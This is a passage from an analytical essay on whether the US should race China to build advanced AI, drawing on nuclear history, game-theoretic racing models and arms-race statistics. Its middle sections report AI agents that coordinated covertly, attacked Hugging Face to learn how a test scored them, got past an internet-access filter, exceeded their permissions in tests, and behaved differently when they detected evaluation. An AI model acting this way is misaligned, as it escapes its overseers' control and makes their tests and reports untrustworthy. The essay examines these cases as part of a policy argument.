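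Advocates of racing can reply that AI, unlike a bomb, might speed up its own development. Suppose an American AI makes research ten times faster, and China builds an equally good one six months later. In those six months the United States would make as much progress as it used to make in five years. After that China would be moving just as fast, still six months behind. Such rapid progress could therefore make a short lead far more powerful, but it would not make the lead last longer unless the leader used its advantage to stop the rival or had enough extra chips to keep widening the gap.

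### What the United States did with its monopoly

In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, offering to give up its atomic bombs once a system of international control was working. An international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of atomic work, from mining onwards, and inspected all countries. No country could have used a veto to protect itself from punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

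The Soviet objection to the plan had some basis. Until the last stage, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept the bomb, and afterward only the Americans would have known from experience how to build one. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Stalin already saw Hiroshima as a move against him, which Truman had not foreseen. Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the terms. The plan's failure shows that the holder of a monopoly could not get an agreement that left it ahead until the end, but it does not show that no agreement was possible.

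When the Soviets rejected the plan, Russell proposed that the countries favouring international control form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and let inspectors in. He ultimately wanted a world government strong enough to prevent an atomic war between two armed sides. In a letter of May 1948, he said he expected a Soviet occupation to kill most of the educated people of Western Europe and set civilisation there back by centuries before America finally won. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote.

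Scholars still disagree about what to call this. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says Russell proposed a conditional threat to *prevent* war. Perkins, another Russell scholar, largely agrees but describes it as conditional advocacy of preventive war. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war, he replied that it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996). The distinction matters most if the threat is likely to work. By 1948 Russell did not think the Soviets would yield without a fight, so by his own estimate his policy would probably have led to war.

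In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester asks why the United States never exploited its monopoly on atomic bombs. Blackwell's review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, lists the people Quester counts as advocates of preventive war, including Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Quester's explanation is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Truman's behaviour fits this. According to a book extract published by CrimeReads, he so disliked the idea of using atomic bombs again that, almost three years after Hiroshima, his government had no clear policy on when to use them. During the Berlin blockade in July 1948, he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs.

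If Quester is right, two premises of the case for racing conflict. Advocates want a democracy to win because it is less likely to abuse its power, but the same scruples make it less likely to use that power to stop its rivals permanently. Russell saw this problem. He chose America to enforce the peace because it was less imperialistic than the alternatives, and for that reason he doubted that it would bomb Soviet cities.

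### Would more pressure have worked?

This history gives some support to Gentzel's suggestion that a continued American buildup might have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The United States built only 4 bombs in 1947 but 264 in 1950. Part of the increase came from better designs, but a government that had wanted a large stockpile in 1946 could surely have had one sooner. Soviet leaders were also careful. They blockaded Berlin but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it, probably partly because they feared American bombs. A worse race also followed. Burr describes how the Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a massive increase in American military spending.

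But making a government hesitate to attack is easier than making it give up a secret programme it thinks it needs to survive. To enforce such a demand, the United States would have needed to know whether Stalin was complying. It did not even know where his uranium came from, so it would have needed the inspections he had refused. It also did not know that time was short. The strategists told Russell that in a few years the West would be in a better position and the Soviets would still not have the bomb, but the Soviets tested one sixteen months later.

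Quester judged that a preventive war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. After a victory, somebody would have had to watch Soviet industry for decades, and other countries could have built bombs too, as Britain did in 1952. In terms of the earlier formula, Gentzel was right that a worse race was likely and would be very dangerous, but the history gives little reason to believe that an early win would have prevented it.

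Gentzel has since put more weight on a milder idea, that a country which shows it *could* win a race may persuade others not to enter. The late 1940s count against this idea too. Few countries have demonstrated their superiority as clearly as the United States did in 1945, and Stalin responded with a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Gentzel's own condition, that the rival must expect the advantage to last, explains this response, because Soviet physicists had good reason to think they could match it.

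### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who want America to race what it would do after winning. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders realise what they have missed, declare an emergency and start their own race, now knowing that AGI can be built. The United States could hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, or share the technology to buy China off. Or it could enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

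A winner that leaves its rivals alone only postpones the problem, which has some value but not much. In the invented example used earlier, the safer order cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points a year. A two-year lead that then disappeared would cut the risk by about 1.6 points, which is less than the increase from a race that added even two points, let alone ten. To do better, the winner must either coerce its rivals or use its lead to create something that lasts after the lead is gone.

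Coercion has the same problems as Russell's proposal. Gwern says that von Neumann's plan to bomb Moscow could in theory have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen. Asking the new AI for a better plan would not help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work. And someone who privately favours a drastic option cannot count on being the person who decides. Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing never explain how the United States would use powerful AI after getting it first, though Amodei has been more specific.

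The bargains that Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope for are more attractive than a threat of war. A leader in AI might be able to offer new medicines and enormous wealth, whereas Baruch could offer little besides atomic energy. But Stalin refused a bargain that would have left his rival ahead, and the shorter the American lead, the more tempted China would be to do the same and try to catch up.

The leader could also use its lead, without the rival's consent, to work out how to control very powerful AI. If it succeeded, it could publish the methods, which would remain useful after the lead was gone. China would want them too, because no government wants to lose control of its own systems. This is the most convincing answer to Gwern, but the work would have to be finished before the lead ran out. Better methods of control also would not stop a government from using obedient AI for conquest or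 repression, which is the danger that makes many people want America to win.

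## How racing changes the chance of losing control of AI

A lead in an AI race improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to do safety work. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer can test whether it deceives its users or tries to escape the computers it runs on, look for the cause of any bad behaviour, retrain the model and test it again, but competitors keep working in the meantime. The less time a developer can lose without falling behind, the less of this work it will do.

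The builders of the atomic bomb faced a similar choice. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and kill all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but according to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how Teller privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. The project went ahead, partly because the United States feared a German bomb.

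Physicists could use calculations to check Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so its developers would have to learn to control it largely by experimenting on weaker systems, which takes longer than calculating.

### What happened in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that tests advanced AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them.

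OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could still contain the agents, but they had worked together unnoticed to pursue a goal it never gave them. This makes misaligned behaviour hard to dismiss as speculation.

More careful testing could help, but a race encourages quick tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. A quick test that finds nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

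### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and some maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

c − s

wins the race. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

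A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more ability matters compared with recklessness. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for even the largest gap in ability. When μ is 4, it can make up for only a quarter of that gap.

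If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start out completely safe, and neither knows how capable either of them is, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, so the team gains about 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because it adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and the other team does the same.

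They stop when s reaches 0.5. By then a victory is worth only half as much, because the winner's AI fails half the time, and a further cut would cost as much as it gained. The general formula for this case, with n teams, is

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here it gives 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning. They have created an enormous danger and neither has gained any advantage from it.

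If enmity is only 0.5, beating the rival is worth half as much. The first small cut then gains no more than it costs, so both teams stay completely safe. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
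| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by being reckless. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. The average lead is a third with two teams but only a sixth with five.

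Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. It can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness in deciding who wins. The winner among many teams is then likely to be very capable, and very capable teams don't need to take chances. With enmity at 0.5, however, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has already fallen to about 5%.

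Rendall and colleagues mention another danger of having many developers, the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious decides for everybody. For example, if five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

Nobody can measure μ or e for the real contest, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. They also depend heavily on μ. With two bitter enemies who know each other's capabilities, raising μ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 67% to 23%. The time a developer saves by skipping precautions therefore matters a great deal, and it may change from one generation of AI to the next.

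The model optimistically assumes that a team willing to lose the race can always make its AI completely safe, but there may be no way to do that yet at any speed. It also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that governments might think this way. During the Cold War some people said "Better dead than Red", and officials in an AI race might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

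### When a bigger lead or safer technology does not help

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its precautions only once. In the working paper by Stafford and colleagues, two states decide in each period whether to deploy the technology or wait and learn more about it. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. A state that deploys can pick a powerful version, which is more likely to win, or a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states.

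A wide gap between the states lets the leader relax, and it is safer than a close race when the states are only moderately hostile, or when the laggard is too weak to have much chance even if it takes risks. In those cases, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard is dangerous because it can still win, though only by cutting corners, and the total risk would fall if it caught up.

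The leader may then become more reckless too. If it expects its rival to deploy an unsafe system, it has a reason to deploy first, both to win the race and to prevent that deployment.

A longer American lead would not necessarily make the race safer. China, which ChinaTalk estimates is six to seven months behind, is certainly a capable competitor. If its leaders came to see an American victory as intolerable, lengthening the lead from six months to twelve might only make them more willing to gamble. To prevent that, the lead would have to grow until they gave up hope of catching up, and chip controls have not come close to achieving this. Lowering enmity is a more dependable way to reduce the risk, since Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged.

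Better safety technology can also raise the risk of disaster if it leads states to use more dangerous systems. In an invented example, states avoid a powerful system with a 20% risk of disaster and use a weaker one with a 5% risk. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 10%. The states now think it worth using, so the total risk rises from 5% to 10%. If the researchers had cut the risk to 3%, switching would have lowered the total risk.

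Stafford and colleagues conclude that, past a certain point, any further improvement in safety lowers the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are already using dangerous versions of the technology. Safety research is most likely to backfire when it makes a reckless choice just safe enough to be tempting. A leader that published partial methods of control, hoping to benefit everyone, might therefore encourage its competitors to build systems that they would otherwise have left alone.

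Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, a state whose performance (capability minus safety) is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a lead of 0.2, the state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then brings a large increase in the chance of victory. When research is very unpredictable, cutting corners achieves less.

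Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information also changes when luck helps decide the race. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are nearly level and abandon their precautions, or discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut them. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so it is normally safer for states to know about each other's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

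Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

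The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would choose safety more often. The results supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, and they seemed to do so more often when they were behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment. The evidence for the effect of position is especially weak, since the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas losing control of AI would hurt everybody. Still, many players kept making unsafe choices even when the risk could reach 90%, which is a reason not to assume that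 competitors will slow down simply because the danger is high.

### Whether racing speeds up safety research

Advocates of racing have a good answer to the claim that haste leaves less time for safety research. If that research depends on building more capable AI, slowing AI development will slow safety research too. Researchers can learn only so much from weak systems, and the methods they develop may fail on stronger ones. More capable AI could also do some of the research. In 2023, for example, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher that would work out how to align later systems.

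Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that the chance of losing control depends on how much safety work people and machines finish before AI reaches the next level of capability. If racing doubles the speed of development, better models replace each generation in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

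The effects of having less time at the frontier and spending a smaller share of effort on safety multiply. Suppose a generation of AI can do 100 units of research a month. A careful developer keeps it at the frontier for twelve months and spends 30% of its effort on safety, which comes to 360 units of safety research. A racing developer moves on after six months and spends 10%, which comes to 60. The racing developer would need six times as much computing power to do as much safety work as the careful one. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an advocate of racing must say how much of the extra research capacity will go to safety.

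Speed also makes existing safety research less useful, because much of that research produces warnings that prevent a disaster only if the developer then stops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays within the range it knows how to control. Evaluations provide the warnings by showing when the AI is about to leave that range.

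Governments also need time to pass laws, and societies need time to decide which jobs and decisions to hand over to machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that competition could lead people to transfer power to AI one step at a time, because anyone who refused would fall behind. Humans might eventually be unable to take that power back. Faster alignment research would do little to prevent this, because it could happen even if every system did what its owner asked.

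### Whether a front-runner would spend its lead

These models give some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make AI safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But that leader knows exactly how far ahead it is and chooses the level of precautions that suits it best. A real leader has to be willing to stop without being sure how close its rivals are.

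OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding them) stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

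OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Advocates of racing can fairly say that a leading company gave up time and money for safety during a race. A two-week pause uses only about 7% of a lead of six or seven months, so a front-runner could take several such pauses and still be ahead. The decision about GPT-6.1 is the best evidence for their view, because OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests before releasing the model.

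The training pauses are less reassuring, because OpenAI stopped after its agents had misbehaved, and the September incident came just over three weeks after the large training run was free to go ahead. Aschenbrenner was counting on the front-runner to pause for months before the most dangerous stage. Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows that it would do that if superintelligence were near and a competitor were close behind.

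Anthropic's record is mixed too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But in August it halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

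The February change supports half of Aschenbrenner's argument, since it implies that Anthropic would be more willing to stop if it were well ahead. It also reveals a gap in the other half, because the closest competitors to Anthropic and OpenAI are usually other American companies. If two American companies are a month apart, neither has six months to spare, however far behind China is. Racing harder as a country and imposing chip controls on China do not widen the gap between them.

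Only the government could use the national lead to slow down, by making all American developers do so together, and officials have refused. Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not. Later that month Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Rendall and colleagues say that his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They note that in early 2025 the administration set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, including most of those working on AI.

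The officials who would control an American lead currently treat any pause as a defeat. Someone who believes that will not use six months of a twelve-month lead for safety, because the same argument for keeping the lead will apply every month. These officials might change their minds if the danger became more obvious.

The leader in an AI race would probably be most tempted to keep going when a pause mattered most. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is highest. If the leader's AI were making ten months of ordinary progress every month, a one-month pause would lose ten months of progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that losing control during such rapid growth would leave no country with a strategic advantage.

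### A careless rival in front

The best reply from those who favor racing is that somebody will take these risks anyway. Most of the danger exists whatever a careful developer does if China or a reckless company is already racing. A careful developer who holds back only makes it more likely that the first superintelligence will come from people who don't care about safety.

This can be a sound argument. Suppose that a careful developer has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI if it takes its time, while a careless rival has a 30% chance. As in the earlier illustration, the careful developer has an 80% chance of winning if it races, and a 60% chance if it holds back while the rival races anyway. If it holds back, the total risk is

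0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

Racing lowers the total risk as long as the careful developer's own risk stays below about 11%. That developer can therefore take many shortcuts, but it can't become as careless as its rival. If its racing also frightened the rival into taking more chances, raising the rival's risk from 30% to 40%, the limit would fall to about 9%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that the rival will race anyway. They say that no country is guaranteed to race, and that a country's opponents are much less likely to race if it holds back. Racing may convince an opponent that mutual restraint is impossible. They also point out that researchers were still moving between countries when the paper was written in July 2025, which adds to the signs discussed earlier that no full race has begun.

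If they are right, holding back could be safer than racing. If it persuaded the rival to slow down and take more care, so that the rival's risk fell to 15% and the careful developer had a 90% chance of winning, the total risk would be 6%. Racing would carry a higher total risk, because a rival with a 20% chance of winning and a 30% risk would add six percentage points on top of the developer's own risk.

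Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their view in a table of payoffs. In their version of the pro-racing view, countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. In their own view, the payoff from mutual racing falls to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff from racing alone falls to 3, because victory might not bring dominance. A country that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

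So their argument does not defeat the racers' reply in its strongest case, where the opponent is certain to race whatever happens. They explicitly take no position on what a country should do in that case, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. They do note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary, in which case even their revised payoffs are too favorable to racing.

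If the main fear is losing control, rivals should be compared by how careful their developers would be, and a democratic government does not guarantee care. American officials who cite Chinese carelessness would need evidence that Chinese developers are substantially worse than American ones at controlling their systems, and would stay worse if the Americans hurried. Anthropic's figures on Chinese safety practices mostly concern misuse and do not show this.

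## How a buildup changes the chance of war

Racing for AI or weapons also changes the chance that the racers will fight. An increase in the chance of a catastrophic war adds to C, the extra existential risk of the race, while a decrease counts in the race's favour. Political scientists have two models of how arming affects the chance of war, which lead to opposite advice.

### Deterrence and the spiral

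In the deterrence model, a weak state is more likely to be attacked. An aggressive state compares what it could gain from a war with what it could lose, so a neighbour that arms makes attack less attractive. People who hold this view often point to the 1930s, when Britain and France rearmed late and Hitler took one country after another.

In the spiral model, arming provokes the attack it was meant to prevent. The security dilemma leads the rival to buy more weapons too, and the first state takes this as proof of hostility. The classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), uses the naval race before the First World War as an example. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Grey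 was right about the danger to Britain, but the British often forgot that their own navy could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Governments in a spiral may not consider restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Bessent's argument against a pause also leaves out the possibility that both sides would hold back.

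The two models can each be right about a different kind of rival. Let g be the chance that the rival is looking for an opportunity to attack, and d the amount by which arming lowers the chance of war with such a rival. Let s be the amount by which arming raises the chance of war with a rival that only wants to be safe. Then arming makes war less likely if

g × d > (1 − g) × s

Suppose, with invented figures, that arming cuts the chance of war with an aggressor from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of war with a frightened rival from 1% to 4%. Arming then lowers the overall risk only if the chance that the rival is an aggressor is above 23%. If a frightened rival is more easily provoked, and arming raises the chance of war with it to 13% instead of 4%, the threshold rises to 55%. A government therefore needs to know both what its rival wants and how threatening its own weapons look to that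 rival.

### Which model applies

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

The balance between offence and defence affects how far an arms race will go. If each side can offset a dollar of its rival's new forces with 50 cents of its own, an extra dollar leads to responses of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the race stops after the two sides have spent two dollars in total. If each needs $1.20 to offset a dollar, every response is bigger than the last and the race doesn't stop on its own.

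Whether offence or defence has the advantage also affects what states do in a crisis. If the side that strikes first will probably win, a state that fears war has a reason to start it. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) summarises the traditional argument that an advantage for offence tempts states that want to change the existing order and can also lead peaceful states to attack out of fear. If defence has the advantage, a frightened state does better to prepare for an attack and wait.

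Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence matter even if they are wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that offence had the advantage, because Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive. They expected the winner of the next war to lose little, and thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. According to Jervis, if the armies had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The navies knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns favoured the defence, so they prepared to defend themselves at the start of the war.

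Combining the balance with whether observers can tell weapons apart gives four possible situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell the weapons apart** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states have to arm like aggressors | States alarm each other without meaning to, but all can be fairly secure |
| **Observers can tell the weapons apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors have an opportunity | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

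AI belongs in the top row, because a data centre that designs medicines looks the same from outside as one that designs weapons. Analysts disagree about which column it belongs in. If Fearon is right that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces, defence keeps the advantage where it matters most. But leaders who believe that whoever wins AI wins everything will behave as if they were in the top left-hand corner, where attack has the advantage, as the generals did in 1914.

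The rival's aims also matter, even when technology favours defence. After the First World War, Britain and France expected defence to have the advantage and worried about provoking Germany unnecessarily. Their restraint would have worked if Germany had been content with the status quo, but Hitler was not, and he looked for tactics that could break a defensive line. Charles Glaser, who extended Jervis's theory, puts more weight on motives and on what each side knows about them. He argues that a state that keeps buying offensive weapons when it could already defend itself gives its rival reason to think it is greedy.

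Jervis adds that a state can more safely trust others when being cheated would not ruin it. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The AI debate divides in the same way, because people who believe a few months' lead could be decisive will see restraint as reckless, while those who think a country could recover from being second can wait to see what the rival does.

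### What the statistics show

Arms races should make war less common under the deterrence model and more common under the spiral model. Researchers have tried to settle the question by counting how often arms races are followed by war.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. To measure an arms race, he estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two growth rates. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

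These figures are unreliable. Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, describes the main criticisms. Wallace never published the data behind his measure, and others could not reproduce it. His method multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so it could count a buildup by one side as a race. Rates of 20% and 1% give the same product as two rates of about 4.5%. Much of his evidence came from the world wars, which he split into many separate disputes between pairs of countries. One of these was the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945, when a world war was already under way.

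Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with a different measure and different rules for counting disputes, and the relationship almost disappeared. War followed 25% of the disputes with an arms race and 14% of those without. With so few cases, a gap of that size would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the link between arms races and war using different combinations of measures and lists of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant with every combination, and it remained when she removed the controversial cases from the world wars. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. Miller found a similar pattern in newer data on confrontations between rivals, counting a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people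 died.

| | Kind of dispute | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Between major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | Between major powers | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | Major-power disputes | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | Between strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

(Miller's version of Diehl's table swaps two of the numbers. The row above fits the percentages in Diehl's own summary.)

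Apart from Wallace's, these results are fairly consistent. War is roughly two or three times as common after an arms race, but about three-quarters of the disputes that follow one do not lead to war. Most wars also begin without a race. In Miller's data, 20 of the 200 wars followed a race, and about eight of those would have been expected at the ordinary rate, so arms races would account for about 12 wars even if they caused all of the increase. In Sample's data on major powers, whose wars are the most dangerous for humanity, they would account for about 10 of 31 wars on the same assumption.

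A study that looks only at disputes that occurred cannot show whether arms races *prevent* disputes. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals do not arm and have 20 crises, four of which lead to war. Another 100 pairs arm, which deters half the crises they would otherwise have had, so they have ten, three of which lead to war. A researcher who studied only the crises would find that 30% led to war after arming and 20% without it, even though arming had reduced the number of wars from four to three.

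Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not the rivals had a dispute. Rivals in a race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals. If deterrence worked, they should have had fewer disputes. This is the most damaging result for the view that arms races keep the peace.

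A correlation between arms races and war does not prove that racing causes war. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so a race may be a symptom of a quarrel that would have led to war anyway. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, argued that researchers needed to test whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious, while also considering other causes. Gibler and colleagues partly did this by comparing rivals only with other rivals and by modelling disputes and wars separately. But no dataset records what leaders privately expected, and a government that has secretly decided on war will usually arm first.

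*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper by two economists covering 161 countries over 75 years, offers some support for deterrence. (This is Joao Monteiro, not the author of *Unrest Assured*.) Benmelech and Monteiro found that higher military spending had no significant effect on the risk of conflict in the short run, but a 12% rise in spending went with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries in their data were in conflict 26% of the time, so the fall is only about half a percentage point. They argue that the true benefit may be larger, since countries spend more when they expect trouble, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. Growing wealth could bias the result the other way, because richer countries can afford bigger armies and also tend to have fewer civil wars.

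The study is of limited use for judging a race between great powers, because nearly all the conflicts in it were civil wars. In the main analysis, military spending had no discernible effect on wars between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of countries and found no significant effect on direct conflict between them. Higher spending was associated with fewer conflicts only when they also counted indirect ones, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that result is based on 61 conflicts. Higher spending was also associated with more battle deaths each year, so if a buildup fails to prevent a war, the war may be deadlier.

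The fall in conflict was larger in democracies, at 3.6%, while in autocracies the same rise in spending was associated with a 0.84% increase in conflict. An advocate of an American lead could take this as evidence that democracies arm to deter and dictatorships arm to attack. But the researchers measured each country's total spending, not arms races, and an autocracy may still respond to a democracy's buildup.

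Together, the studies make it hard to argue that arms races between rivals usually prevent war. They are much weaker evidence about how many wars the races cause. They also measure ordinary military buildups, and Miller himself says that conclusions about warships, or even nuclear weapons, are hard to apply to competition today. If AI could give one side a decisive advantage, it would create a motive for war that few earlier races did.

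### Preventive war

In a preventive war, a government attacks because it fears a rival's future strength. In pre-emption, it attacks because it thinks the rival is about to. Bismarck once called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but Jervis quotes him as also saying that no government would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment if it thought war was inevitable.

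A simple calculation shows when the temptation is strong. Let p be a state's chance of winning if it attacks now, V the value of everything at stake, c the cost of the war, and K what it expects to keep if it waits. It gains by attacking if

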